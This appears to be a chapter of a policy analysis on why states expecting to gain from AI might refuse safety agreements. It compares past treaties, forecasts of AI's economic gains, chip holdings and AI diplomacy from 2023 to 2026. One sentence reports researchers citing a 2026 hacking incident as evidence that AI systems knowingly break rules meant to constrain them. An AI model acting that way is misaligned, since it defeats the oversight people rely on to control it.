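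The allowances also weakened the treaty's limits on emissions, because every ton Russia sold would let the buyer emit another ton. Sales were lower than hoped, partly because the American withdrawal had removed the largest likely buyer. Russia's ratification brought the Kyoto Protocol into force but did not reduce Russia's emissions, and Russia refused to take a target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020.

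### Exporters of genetically modified crops

In 1999 the United States, Argentina and Canada grew about 99% of the world's genetically modified crops by area. They wanted to sell these crops freely, while many importing countries wanted the right to approve each new organism before it arrived. Negotiations on this right eventually led to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The three exporters formed the Miami Group with Australia, Chile and Uruguay, and in February 1999 the group rejected a draft that most other delegations were ready to accept. Because the delegates worked by consensus, their meeting in Cartagena, Colombia, ended without a protocol. The United States helped block the draft even though it had no vote, since it had never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity.

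This was a straightforward case of blocking, because the exporters might lose sales to any country that gained the right to refuse their crops.

Eleven months later, in Montreal, the delegates adopted a protocol with lighter rules for the most valuable part of the trade. An exporter needs the importing country's consent before its first shipment of organisms that will enter the environment, such as seeds for planting. For grain used as food or animal feed, a country that approves a new crop only has to report the approval to a shared database, and the shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" modified organisms. The delegates left out most medicines for humans. They disagreed over whether trade law should come first, and settled the dispute by putting both sides' positions in the preamble. But importing countries kept the right to refuse an organism when the science is uncertain.

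The concessions got the protocol adopted, but Uruguay was the only one of the six Miami Group countries that later joined it. The protocol can work without the others because importing countries control their own borders, and an American company that ships grain has to obey the law of the country that receives the grain. However, countries that stayed out kept their rights under trade law. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions at the WTO in 2003, the panel declined to apply the protocol because the three had not joined it.

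Countries that import AI services could regulate them in a similar way. These rules would protect buyers from harmful products, but not from a dangerous system that its developer never exports.

### The ocean floor

In the 1970s, mining companies hoped to collect polymetallic nodules, lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt on the deep seabed. American companies were among the best placed to do it. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea put the minerals beyond national waters under an International Seabed Authority. The Authority is meant to control mining there for the benefit of all humankind, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

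President Reagan refused to sign the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea because he objected to its limits on seabed mining production, its rules forcing companies to share their technology, and a procedure that let other states change the terms without American consent. The United States already had an alternative, since a 1980 law allowed it to license its own companies to mine the seabed in international waters.

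In 1994 the other states rewrote the mining rules to meet most of these objections. They dropped the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology, and they guaranteed a seat on the Authority's council to the state that then had the largest economy. Within a few years, these concessions had persuaded most of the reluctant industrial states to join, including Germany, Japan, France and Britain. The United States, whose objections the concessions chiefly addressed, has not joined. President Clinton signed the new agreement, but the Senate, which has to approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, has never voted on it.

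For three decades this hardly mattered, because nobody could mine the deep seabed at a profit. Then, in April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing under the 1980 law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied through its American subsidiary to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* describes a January 2026 rule that merged public consultation on exploration licences with consultation on mining permits.

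NOAA has since certified one of the company's applications to explore. The area covers about 122,000 square kilometres and, by the company's estimate, holds 1.02 billion tonnes of nodules (*The Metals Company's seabed exploration license application passes regulatory milestone*). Conservation groups sued in September 2026 because the agency had not released the documents behind the certification (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026).

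The company has also applied to mine another area. NOAA scheduled a public hearing on the application for 13 October, and the company expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The company's shares rose 13% on the news.

The Authority had still not adopted rules for commercial mining in October 2026. *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure* (Bottollier-Depois, 2025) reported that the Authority's council had gone through 107 draft regulations line by line and was still far from agreement. *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (Greenpeace International, 2026) reports that 46 states favour a moratorium. Greenpeace also complains that the council extended an exploration contract held by a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The firm can therefore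 pursue an American permit without losing its place in the treaty system, and the members passed up an obvious chance to penalise it.

Lawyers disagree about what states outside a treaty still owe its members. *The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law obliges the United States to prevent pollution and assess the environmental effects of mining in advance, whether or not it has joined the convention. Clouds of sediment from mining drift beyond licensed areas. Even if this argument is right, the members would still need a way to make a powerful outsider comply.

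### What the concessions bought

| Treaty | Reluctant states | Offer or threat | Did they join? | What the treaty lost | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur seals | Canada (through Britain), Japan | Skins and early cash; closed ports and markets | Yes | Almost nothing | Failed in 1897 |
| Montreal | China, India | Fund and delay; trade ban | Yes | Time | Could start, but not last |
| Kyoto | Russia | Spare allowances, forest credits, help with WTO entry | Yes, with a target for one period | Any real limit on Russia | Could not take effect |
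| Cartagena | Miami Group | Lighter rules for grain | Only Uruguay | Prior consent for most of the trade | Works at importers' borders |
| Law of the Sea (mining) | United States | Rewritten rules and a guaranteed seat | No | Production limits, technology transfer | Worked until mining looked profitable |

Paying reluctant states to join worked better than weakening the treaty to attract them. In the fur seal treaty and the Montreal Protocol, the reluctant states received benefits as members and would have faced a trade penalty if they had stayed out. In the Cartagena and seabed negotiations, the other states weakened the text first and hoped the holdouts would then join. But a holdout benefits from the weaker rules whether or not it joins.

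The two successful payments also gave the reluctant states what they wanted. Canada and Japan received sealskins, and China and India received help to get refrigeration without CFCs. But the United States objected to the seabed rules partly on principle, which made it harder to say what would have satisfied enough senators.

But five cases are very weak evidence. An inducement that works half the time would still succeed in three out of three cases one time in eight. These treaties are also famous, and historians write less about proposals that a reluctant state blocked before anyone drafted a text. The reluctant states' motives must mostly be inferred from timing and public statements, and leaders may exaggerate how much they needed persuading. In several cases, the other states offered money, delay and trade pressure together, so their effects can't be separated. No state in any of the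 five cases expected to gain a decisive military advantage.

### Arms control between unequal powers

Arms agreements come closer to AI in that respect, and there are many more of them. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) identifies about 225 since 1713, or roughly seven a decade worldwide. By her comparison, they are only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. The total includes agreements that a winner imposed on a loser, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so states freely chose fewer than that. It also leaves out failed attempts and rivals that never tried, so it doesn't measure how likely a negotiation is to succeed.

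The arms races that Coe and Vaynman studied, including the Cold War, account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, and many attempts to limit them failed. *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares 22 cases since the First World War and finds that national limits between rival great powers were more likely to fail.

Vaynman argues that political upheaval can make an agreement possible. A state that is 90% sure its rival would cheat will not sign. If new leadership in the rival country lowers that figure to 50%, an agreement may become worth the risk, provided it includes intrusive monitoring. In September 1987, American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Three months later, the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. If she is right, a state that expects to win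 may change its mind about an agreement even if its interests do not change. But her argument concerns doubts about a rival's intentions, and a state that is confident of winning a race may refuse even if it trusts its rival.

Stronger powers have often signed agreements that protected their position. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists advantage over a rival as one of three aims of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's negotiation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Coe and Vaynman cite related research showing that the United States favoured limits on the kinds of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. The 1987 missile treaty had this effect. It required both sides to eliminate all the missiles it covered, so the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

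The two superpowers also had a common interest in holding others back. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that they used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance of world politics. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons, while its other members agreed to forgo them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy. A state that leads in AI might find such a bargain attractive, but the excluded states would have less reason to accept it.

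Other privileges are written into the institutions that supervise agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 13 of the 35 seats on its governing board to states with advanced nuclear technology (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It also helps its members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and its counterpart for chemical weapons helps with peaceful uses of chemistry. *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance* (2013) finds that since 1945 new forms of inequality in arms control have repeatedly replaced or supplemented the old ones.

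A different approach is to leave the strongest states out. The governments that negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines excluded states likely to obstruct the talks and adopted a strict text over the objections of the United States and other major powers. The strategy was harder to repeat because, according to *Changing History*, militarily strong states used their resources to weaken later agreements whose value they doubted.

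The landmine ban has also become harder to sustain for countries that border a powerful non-member. Research by Tobias Risse, as summarised by the Peace Research Center Prague, finds that rivalry with a stronger state discourages smaller powers from supporting arms control. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the ban, citing the threat from Russia, which had never joined it.

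## Who expects to gain from AI, and how sure they are

Governments rarely publish what they expect to gain by refusing an agreement, so outsiders have to infer it from economic forecasts, figures on who holds the chips and the money, and what leaders say and do. For AI, these sources differ widely. Economists mostly expect every region to gain, by fairly similar amounts, while the American president talks as if only one country can win.

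### How economists divide the gains

*The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) uses a model from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to estimate how much AI would raise each region's output over ten years. It scales a benchmark for AI's effect on productivity by each region's exposure, preparedness and access. Exposure is the share of workers whose jobs overlap most with what AI can do. Preparedness combines digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is the ability to get the necessary chips, data and software, which the main scenarios assume every region has.

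| Region | Gain in output, low scenario | Gain in output, high scenario |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| Other advanced economies | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| EU and Switzerland | 1.5% | 4.4% |
| China | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, and Russia | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Low-income countries | 0.9% | 2.7% |

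The United States comes first mainly because so many Americans do office and professional work. In services that countries seldom trade, such as health and education, 67% of American workers are in highly exposed jobs, compared with 43% in China. Cerutti and colleagues note that they may understate China's gain, because counting exposed workers may not fully capture how much AI could improve factory robots.

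No region loses in these scenarios, and the differences are small by the standards of great-power rivalry. In the high scenario, the American economy grows by only about 1.8% relative to China's over the decade. *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives a 2026 growth forecast of 4.5% for China. At that rate, China's economy grows by 1.8% in about five months.

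In the model, countries also gain from using AI, whoever built it. A cap on the largest training runs would leave existing systems in use, so the United States might lose only part of its 5.4%. An agreement that restricted the spread of chips and models would threaten poorer countries more. To represent limited access, Cerutti and colleagues halved the productivity gains of low-income countries and of emerging economies other than China. AI's effect on growth in the United States was then more than three times its effect in low-income countries.

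Forecasters disagree far more about how large the gains from AI will be than about who will gain most. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise American productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, using the same framework, reach a median estimate of 6.8%. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) gives a range from 0.07 to about 1 percentage point a year across studies, most of them about the United States.

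The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) is even more optimistic about Asia and the Pacific, estimating in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could add around 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth. If that lasted ten years, the region's economy would be more than a fifth larger than without AI. Cerutti and colleagues project a gain of 3% to 3.5% for China and the rest of emerging Asia. Because forecasts differ this much, a government can find a respectable one to support almost any expectation.

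*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) draws on records of how people in many countries use Anthropic's models, and values the time saved at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. In developing economies, a small group of professionals produced nearly all of the value. But Anthropic restricts access in China, so its records are a poor guide to gains there, and China is the most important country to compare with the United States.

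Adoption is uneven too. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, but only about 5% of people in many low-income countries use it, compared with two in three in some rich countries.

All these figures describe AI as a tool that makes workers more productive. They don't include the value of a decisive military advantage or the harm from losing control of a powerful system. A government that relied on them would have little reason to risk a catastrophe to win an AI race. A government that believes the race is winner-takes-all must expect something these forecasts leave out.

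### Who has the chips, the models and the money

The United States leads on measures of capability, but the size of its lead depends on what is counted. The table combines estimates from the research group Epoch AI, including its *Geopolitics of AI*, with investment figures from *US vs China*, a website that draws on Stanford University's annual AI Index.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
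| Where AI computing power has ended up since 2022 | 72% | About 10% |
| Performance of large AI computing clusters, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion |

Chinese companies owned an even smaller share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips had been smuggled into China by then, roughly a third of China's total. Including them would raise China's share to about 7.5%.

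China is unlikely to close this gap soon with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory. China's six leading AI firms also earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

The models are much closer. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points on Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, down from at least 17.5 points in early 2023. However, a ranking based on users' preferences is a weak guide to who would build superintelligence first.

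Each side can therefore find reasons for confidence. An American official can point to chips and investment, and a Chinese official to models that are nearly as good on a fraction of the budget. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) lists Chinese advantages in engineering talent, cheap models and control over critical points in the supply chain. Even simple counts, such as patents, vary a good deal with the method. The UNDP credits China with nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, while UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, credits the United States and China with 60% combined.

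Other countries are far behind. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for almost all of the computing power used to train frontier models. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have around 5% of the world's AI computing power by 2031, compared with 15% for China.

New investment is doing little to spread the capacity more widely. Sectors that governments consider strategic, including AI infrastructure and semiconductors, made up 44% of the value of new cross-border investment projects in 2025, up from 16% in 2020, according to UNCTAD's *World Investment Report 2026*. Half of the money in these sectors went to three countries. Low-income and lower-middle-income countries received about 10%, less than half their share in other sectors.

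### What governments say they expect

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. It has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" and pursue "global AI dominance" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

In September 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted the need for some guardrails but blamed the warnings about AI on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". He thus expressed both beliefs that favour refusing a safety agreement, that America's chances are good and that the danger is low.

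Other American politicians weighed the risks differently. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails" but feared that losing the lead to China would threaten national security. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, called for decisive action to slow development. An agreement that the current administration rejected might therefore appeal to a later one.

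Chinese officials talk about AI differently. At the Washington summit, President Xi said that AI should remain "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, spoke of a growing need for cooperation. ABC News also reported that China has accused the United States of trying to build a "monopoly of the AI industry".

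In 2017 the Chinese government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. That doesn't mean it expects to succeed, or that it is racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it wants to build superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks American actors created almost all of the story that China wants to be first.

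Some evidence points the other way. In 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, used his announcement to argue against an American moratorium. Wu speaks for a company rather than the Chinese government, but the government could be pursuing superintelligence without saying so.

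Leaders may sound more confident than they are to reassure investors, please voters or discourage a rival, and they may talk of cooperation to make the other side look like the aggressor. Actions that involve a sacrifice are better evidence of what they believe. In December 2025 Trump announced that American firms could sell Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, and the resulting rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). A government convinced that the winner takes everything would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. But supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, so the decision could also reflect a different idea of how to win.

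The European Commission's 2025 *AI Continent Action Plan* sets out the European Union's ambition to lead in AI, but the EU has relatively few AI chips. In the IMF model, it gains almost as much as the United States because it would use AI widely even if others built it. Its economic interest therefore lies more in buying AI than in racing to build it. It might accept a cap on the most advanced training fairly easily, provided its companies could still buy good models.

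The Gulf states hope to use their energy and capital to become AI powers. The United Arab Emirates has an official strategy to become one of the leading AI nations by 2031. A state that hosts data centres for foreign companies would lose business under a cap on computing power, no matter who won the AI race. The Gulf states' plans also depend on events they don't control. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

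India's government presents AI largely as a means of development. At the AI summit it hosted in 2026, IMF head Kristalina Georgieva said that AI could raise world growth by up to 0.8 percentage points a year (*IMF Chief Kristalina Georgieva Says AI Could Boost Global GDP*, South Asian Herald, 2026). A government that hopes AI will bring development has less to fear from limits on frontier AI than from rules that reserve AI for the countries that already have it.

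Many smaller states may not have a settled expectation about whether they will gain from AI. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to UNCTAD. Some aren't competing to develop advanced AI, so they would probably judge an agreement by the access, money or protection it offered them.

### Whether winning is the safer course

Trump has suggested that winning would itself help to deal with AI's risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a fuller version of the argument in 2024. He argued that a country level with its rival would fall behind if it paused, but one with a comfortable lead could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. With the seven-month lead that Finke estimates, the United States could spend three months on safety work and still be four months ahead.

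The argument is strongest if the rival would be less careful. Suppose a careful leader's system would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival's 30%. If the leader holds back alone and the rival wins, the risk is 30%. If the leader races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first, but haste raises the risk from its own system to 20%. The overall risk is 22%, so racing is safer than holding back alone.

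That result depends on how much danger racing adds. If racing raised the risk from the leader's system to 35%, the overall risk would be 34%, and the leader's attempt to make the world safer would have made it less safe. In both cases, an agreement that made the two sides equally careful would reduce the risk to 10%. An advocate of racing who rejects such an agreement on safety grounds also has to show that the rival would refuse it or cheat.

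Rendall and colleagues reply that a state can lose control of its AI even if it is ahead of its rivals. A lead gives developers more time to learn how to control a superintelligent system, but that may not be enough. If they need a year, a seven-month lead is too short.

They also question Aschenbrenner's assumptions about governments. Like Katzke and Futerman, they warn that a race could provoke an attack or help a would-be dictator at home. An American government might have little interest in safety once it was ahead. The leading country has to be willing to give up part of its lead for safety, and a president who believes that whoever wins the AI race wins overall has a strong reason not to.

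Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has tried to combine the two positions. In September 2026 he called for a slowdown while urging the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions would let American companies slow down without losing their lead. He added that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, so in his view a lead can supplement an agreement but can't replace one.

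### When the two sides' hopes add up to too much

Rival states can both expect to win the same race, even though only one can. In his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon examined how states could fight a war that both would rather settle by a bargain. One reason is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't and has an incentive to exaggerate that strength, so they can misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes such misjudgements more likely, because it is harder to count than missiles or planes and tests of its capabilities are often unreliable.

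Suppose two states are racing to build advanced AI. The winner would get 100 and the loser nothing, with a 20% risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. An agreement would let them share the 100 safely. If each state puts its chance of winning at 50% barring a catastrophe, the race is worth 40 to each. Both could accept any split that gives each at least 40, which leaves 20 to bargain over.

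Now suppose each state puts its chance of winning at 60%. The race is then worth 48 to each, which leaves only 4 of the 100 to bargain over. If each puts its chance at 70%, both would demand 56, and no split of 100 can satisfy them, even though the danger hasn't changed.

In general, if the two states put their own chances at p₁ and p₂ and agree that the risk is r, a deal is possible only if

(1 − r)(p₁ + p₂) ≤ 1

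With accurate beliefs, the two chances add up to 100%. The table shows how far above that they can go.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Highest total of the two chances |
|---|---|
| 10% | 111% |
| 20% | 125% |
| 30% | 143% |
| 40% | 167% |

Because only the total matters, one very confident state can be enough to prevent a deal. If American leaders put their chance of winning at 90% and Chinese leaders put theirs at 40%, the total is 130%, and no deal is possible at a 20% risk, even though the Chinese leaders expect to lose. So the problem remains even without clear evidence that China expects to win.

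When both states believe the race is dangerous, they can be more overconfident about winning and still reach a deal. If they disagree about the danger, the more worried state will accept less. A state that saw a 60% chance of winning and no risk of disaster would demand 60% of the gains. A rival that saw a 50% chance of winning and a 40% risk of disaster would settle for 30%. A deal would still be possible, but its terms would favor the state that ignored the danger.

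The United States and China may also want different things. If their governments share their companies' aims, the United States wants to build the most advanced models and China wants cheaper models to spread, so both could be right to expect success. But these aims partly overlap. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's.

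### Whether 2026 changed the perception of risk

Citizens of the two leading states see AI very differently. In a 2024 Ipsos poll, 83% of respondents in China thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. The US president expects to win, but much of the American public is worried. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, one of the highest shares in the survey, compared with 16% of South Koreans.

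Such polls are weak evidence of a government's own calculations. Respondents may be thinking of jobs, scams or chatbots rather than superintelligence, and Ipsos's online sample in China overrepresents educated city dwellers. Polls are a better guide to what leaders could do without serious public opposition, especially in countries where voters can remove them. In polling cited by Roussel and colleagues, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. An American president who signed an agreement would probably have public support.

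Roussel and colleagues argue that people around the world increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Much of their evidence consists of open letters by experts and separate American polls that asked different questions. The letters and polls show that many people are worried, but not that the worry has grown, and they provide almost no evidence about Chinese leaders' views.

The events of 2026 are a better test. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned in protest at risks he considered reckless. A senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade at 10%. Amodei then called for his slowdown, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly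 agreed, and Altman said he was slowing development at OpenAI.

These warnings changed what companies and legislators were saying. The heads of firms that stood to gain a lot from moving fast announced that they would slow down, which is stronger evidence than a signature on an open letter. Johnson called for a meeting of industry leaders, and Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, expected officials to discuss the next steps that week.

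There is much less sign that they changed Trump's view, since he replied that the feared events wouldn't happen. Greater fear might not have been enough anyway. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Amodei's essay warned of a shared danger, but it caused more suspicion than alarm in Beijing. The foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it included measures to hold China back.

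## The record of AI diplomacy, 2023 to 2026

If states refuse international agreements because they expect to gain from AI, those that expect to gain the most should refuse more often than others. Between 2023 and 2026, governments had about a dozen chances to accept or refuse such an agreement. But almost none of the texts limited what a state could build, so a state that expected to gain could often sign without giving anything up.

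### Four summits

Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to cooperate on research, but accepted no limits.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. China took part but didn't sign. Sixteen companies, including the leading American developers and China's Zhipu AI, came closest to accepting a real limit. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its most severe risks below a threshold. Each company would set its own threshold, and nobody could enforce the promise.

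At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 governments and organisations signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. China, India and France signed, but the United States and Britain declined. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, quotes Vice President JD Vance's warning at the summit that restrictions would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. The British government instead objected that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little about national security.

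The United States signed the declaration of the fourth summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, along with Britain, China and more than 80 others. It was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI, and its initiatives were voluntary. Signing it did not mean that Washington had become more open to international rules. A White House adviser "totally" rejected global AI governance, according to a headline in New India Abroad.

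The Group of Seven (G7), a group of rich democracies, changed its tone in much the same way. In 2023 its members drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers that covered safety research and tests for biological threats. In 2025, as Kraus points out, their leaders issued a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety". The United States signed both, so a list of signatures would not show the change.

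### The Council of Europe and the United Nations

The first legally binding international treaty on AI came from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The treaty requires governments to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

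The treaty's rules are binding, but they barely restrict what made the United States the leader in AI. The United States sought exemptions for private companies, as Kraus notes, and the final text lets each state choose how to deal with the private sector. States also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security. President Biden left office without ratifying it. China took no part in the negotiations, so its absence from the treaty doesn't count as a refusal.

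At the United Nations, the United States first led work on AI and later objected to it. In March 2024 it sponsored the General Assembly's first major resolution on AI, which all 193 members, including China, supported. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed without a vote to set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can impose restrictions, because the panel's 40 experts summarise evidence without recommending policies and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. Both exclude military uses.

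Even so, the United States demanded a vote in February 2026 on appointing the panel's members, calling the panel an overreach by the UN. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour. Paraguay, which has no frontier developer and no prospect of winning an AI race, cast the only other vote against.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, sees another weakness in the UN's practice of working by consensus, which tends to produce whatever the least willing member will accept. This resembles the weakest-link model. It also makes unanimous votes hard to interpret, because a resolution that all 193 members support probably requires none of them to give up much.

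### Military AI

Military uses of AI are a harder test because they offer more direct advantages over a rival. A separate series of summits has dealt with them since 2023. At the first, in The Hague, the United States, China and nearly 60 other countries endorsed a call for responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action".

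Only 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, signed its declaration. Neither the United States nor China did. The declaration wasn't binding either, but it was more specific about testing, training and clear chains of command. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

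The two leading powers' refusal to sign is weak evidence that they refused because they had the most to gain. Of the 85 countries, 50 didn't sign, so if the non-signers had been chosen at random, both leading powers would have been among them about a third of the time. Most of the other 48 had far less advanced AI, and some delegates blamed the low turnout on strained relations between Washington and Europe.

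UN talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are more revealing because many states want a treaty. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member that expects to gain from such weapons can veto the result. At the convention's review conference in 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating binding rules. The United States, Russia and India were among those that opposed this, and the conference agreed only to continue the discussions. A group of government experts then had until the next review conference, in November 2026, to work out what an agreement might contain.

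The General Assembly has no such rule, and it has passed several resolutions that urge states to address the problem of autonomous weapons but don't ban anything. The United States voted for them in 2023 and 2024 under the Biden administration, which had proposed a voluntary code of conduct instead of a treaty. In 2025, the United States joined Russia in voting against a resolution that more than 150 states supported.

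China has been more willing to discuss a ban. In 2018 it said it wanted to prohibit the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not their development. It also defined them so narrowly that a ban might not cover anything an army would want to build. For example, the definition included only weapons that nobody could switch off once launched. Like the United States when it signed the Council of Europe treaty, China was offering to accept a limit that would restrict it little.

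### The Washington summit of September 2026

President Trump and President Xi met in September 2026. Theirs were the only two governments that could have slowed frontier AI by themselves. Before the meeting, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, while OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as ABC News reported. On 23 September, the day Xi's state visit began, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI.

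The main proposal was for the US and China to alert each other to serious AI incidents, which is much more modest than a slowdown. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested it when he met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reported that the Americans kept their export controls on chips out of the discussion and that Beijing didn't immediately say whether it would accept. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges, which took place during trade talks, as candid, in-depth and constructive.

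By the end of the visit, the two sides had agreed on a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet in November. The White House said both sides would use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) still used "artificial intelligence".

Neither government accepted a cap on training, an inspection or a delay. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Nothing obliged any company to slow down, and those that had promised to could still change their minds.

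An incident channel suits two states that both hope to win. If one of them loses control of a system, or a cyberattack looks like the other's work, a quick message could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. The sender has to admit a failure and may reveal what a secret model can do, but the message hardly changes how far one state is ahead of the other. The Americans also left out chips, the subject on which one side's gain would most obviously have been the other's loss.

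At the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their competition makes bold joint action very difficult.

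### The November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He expected a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week to move the dialogue forward.

A week later, neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without a definition of a serious incident, each government can decide for itself when it has something to report, and a state that thinks it is winning has a reason to decide it has nothing to report.

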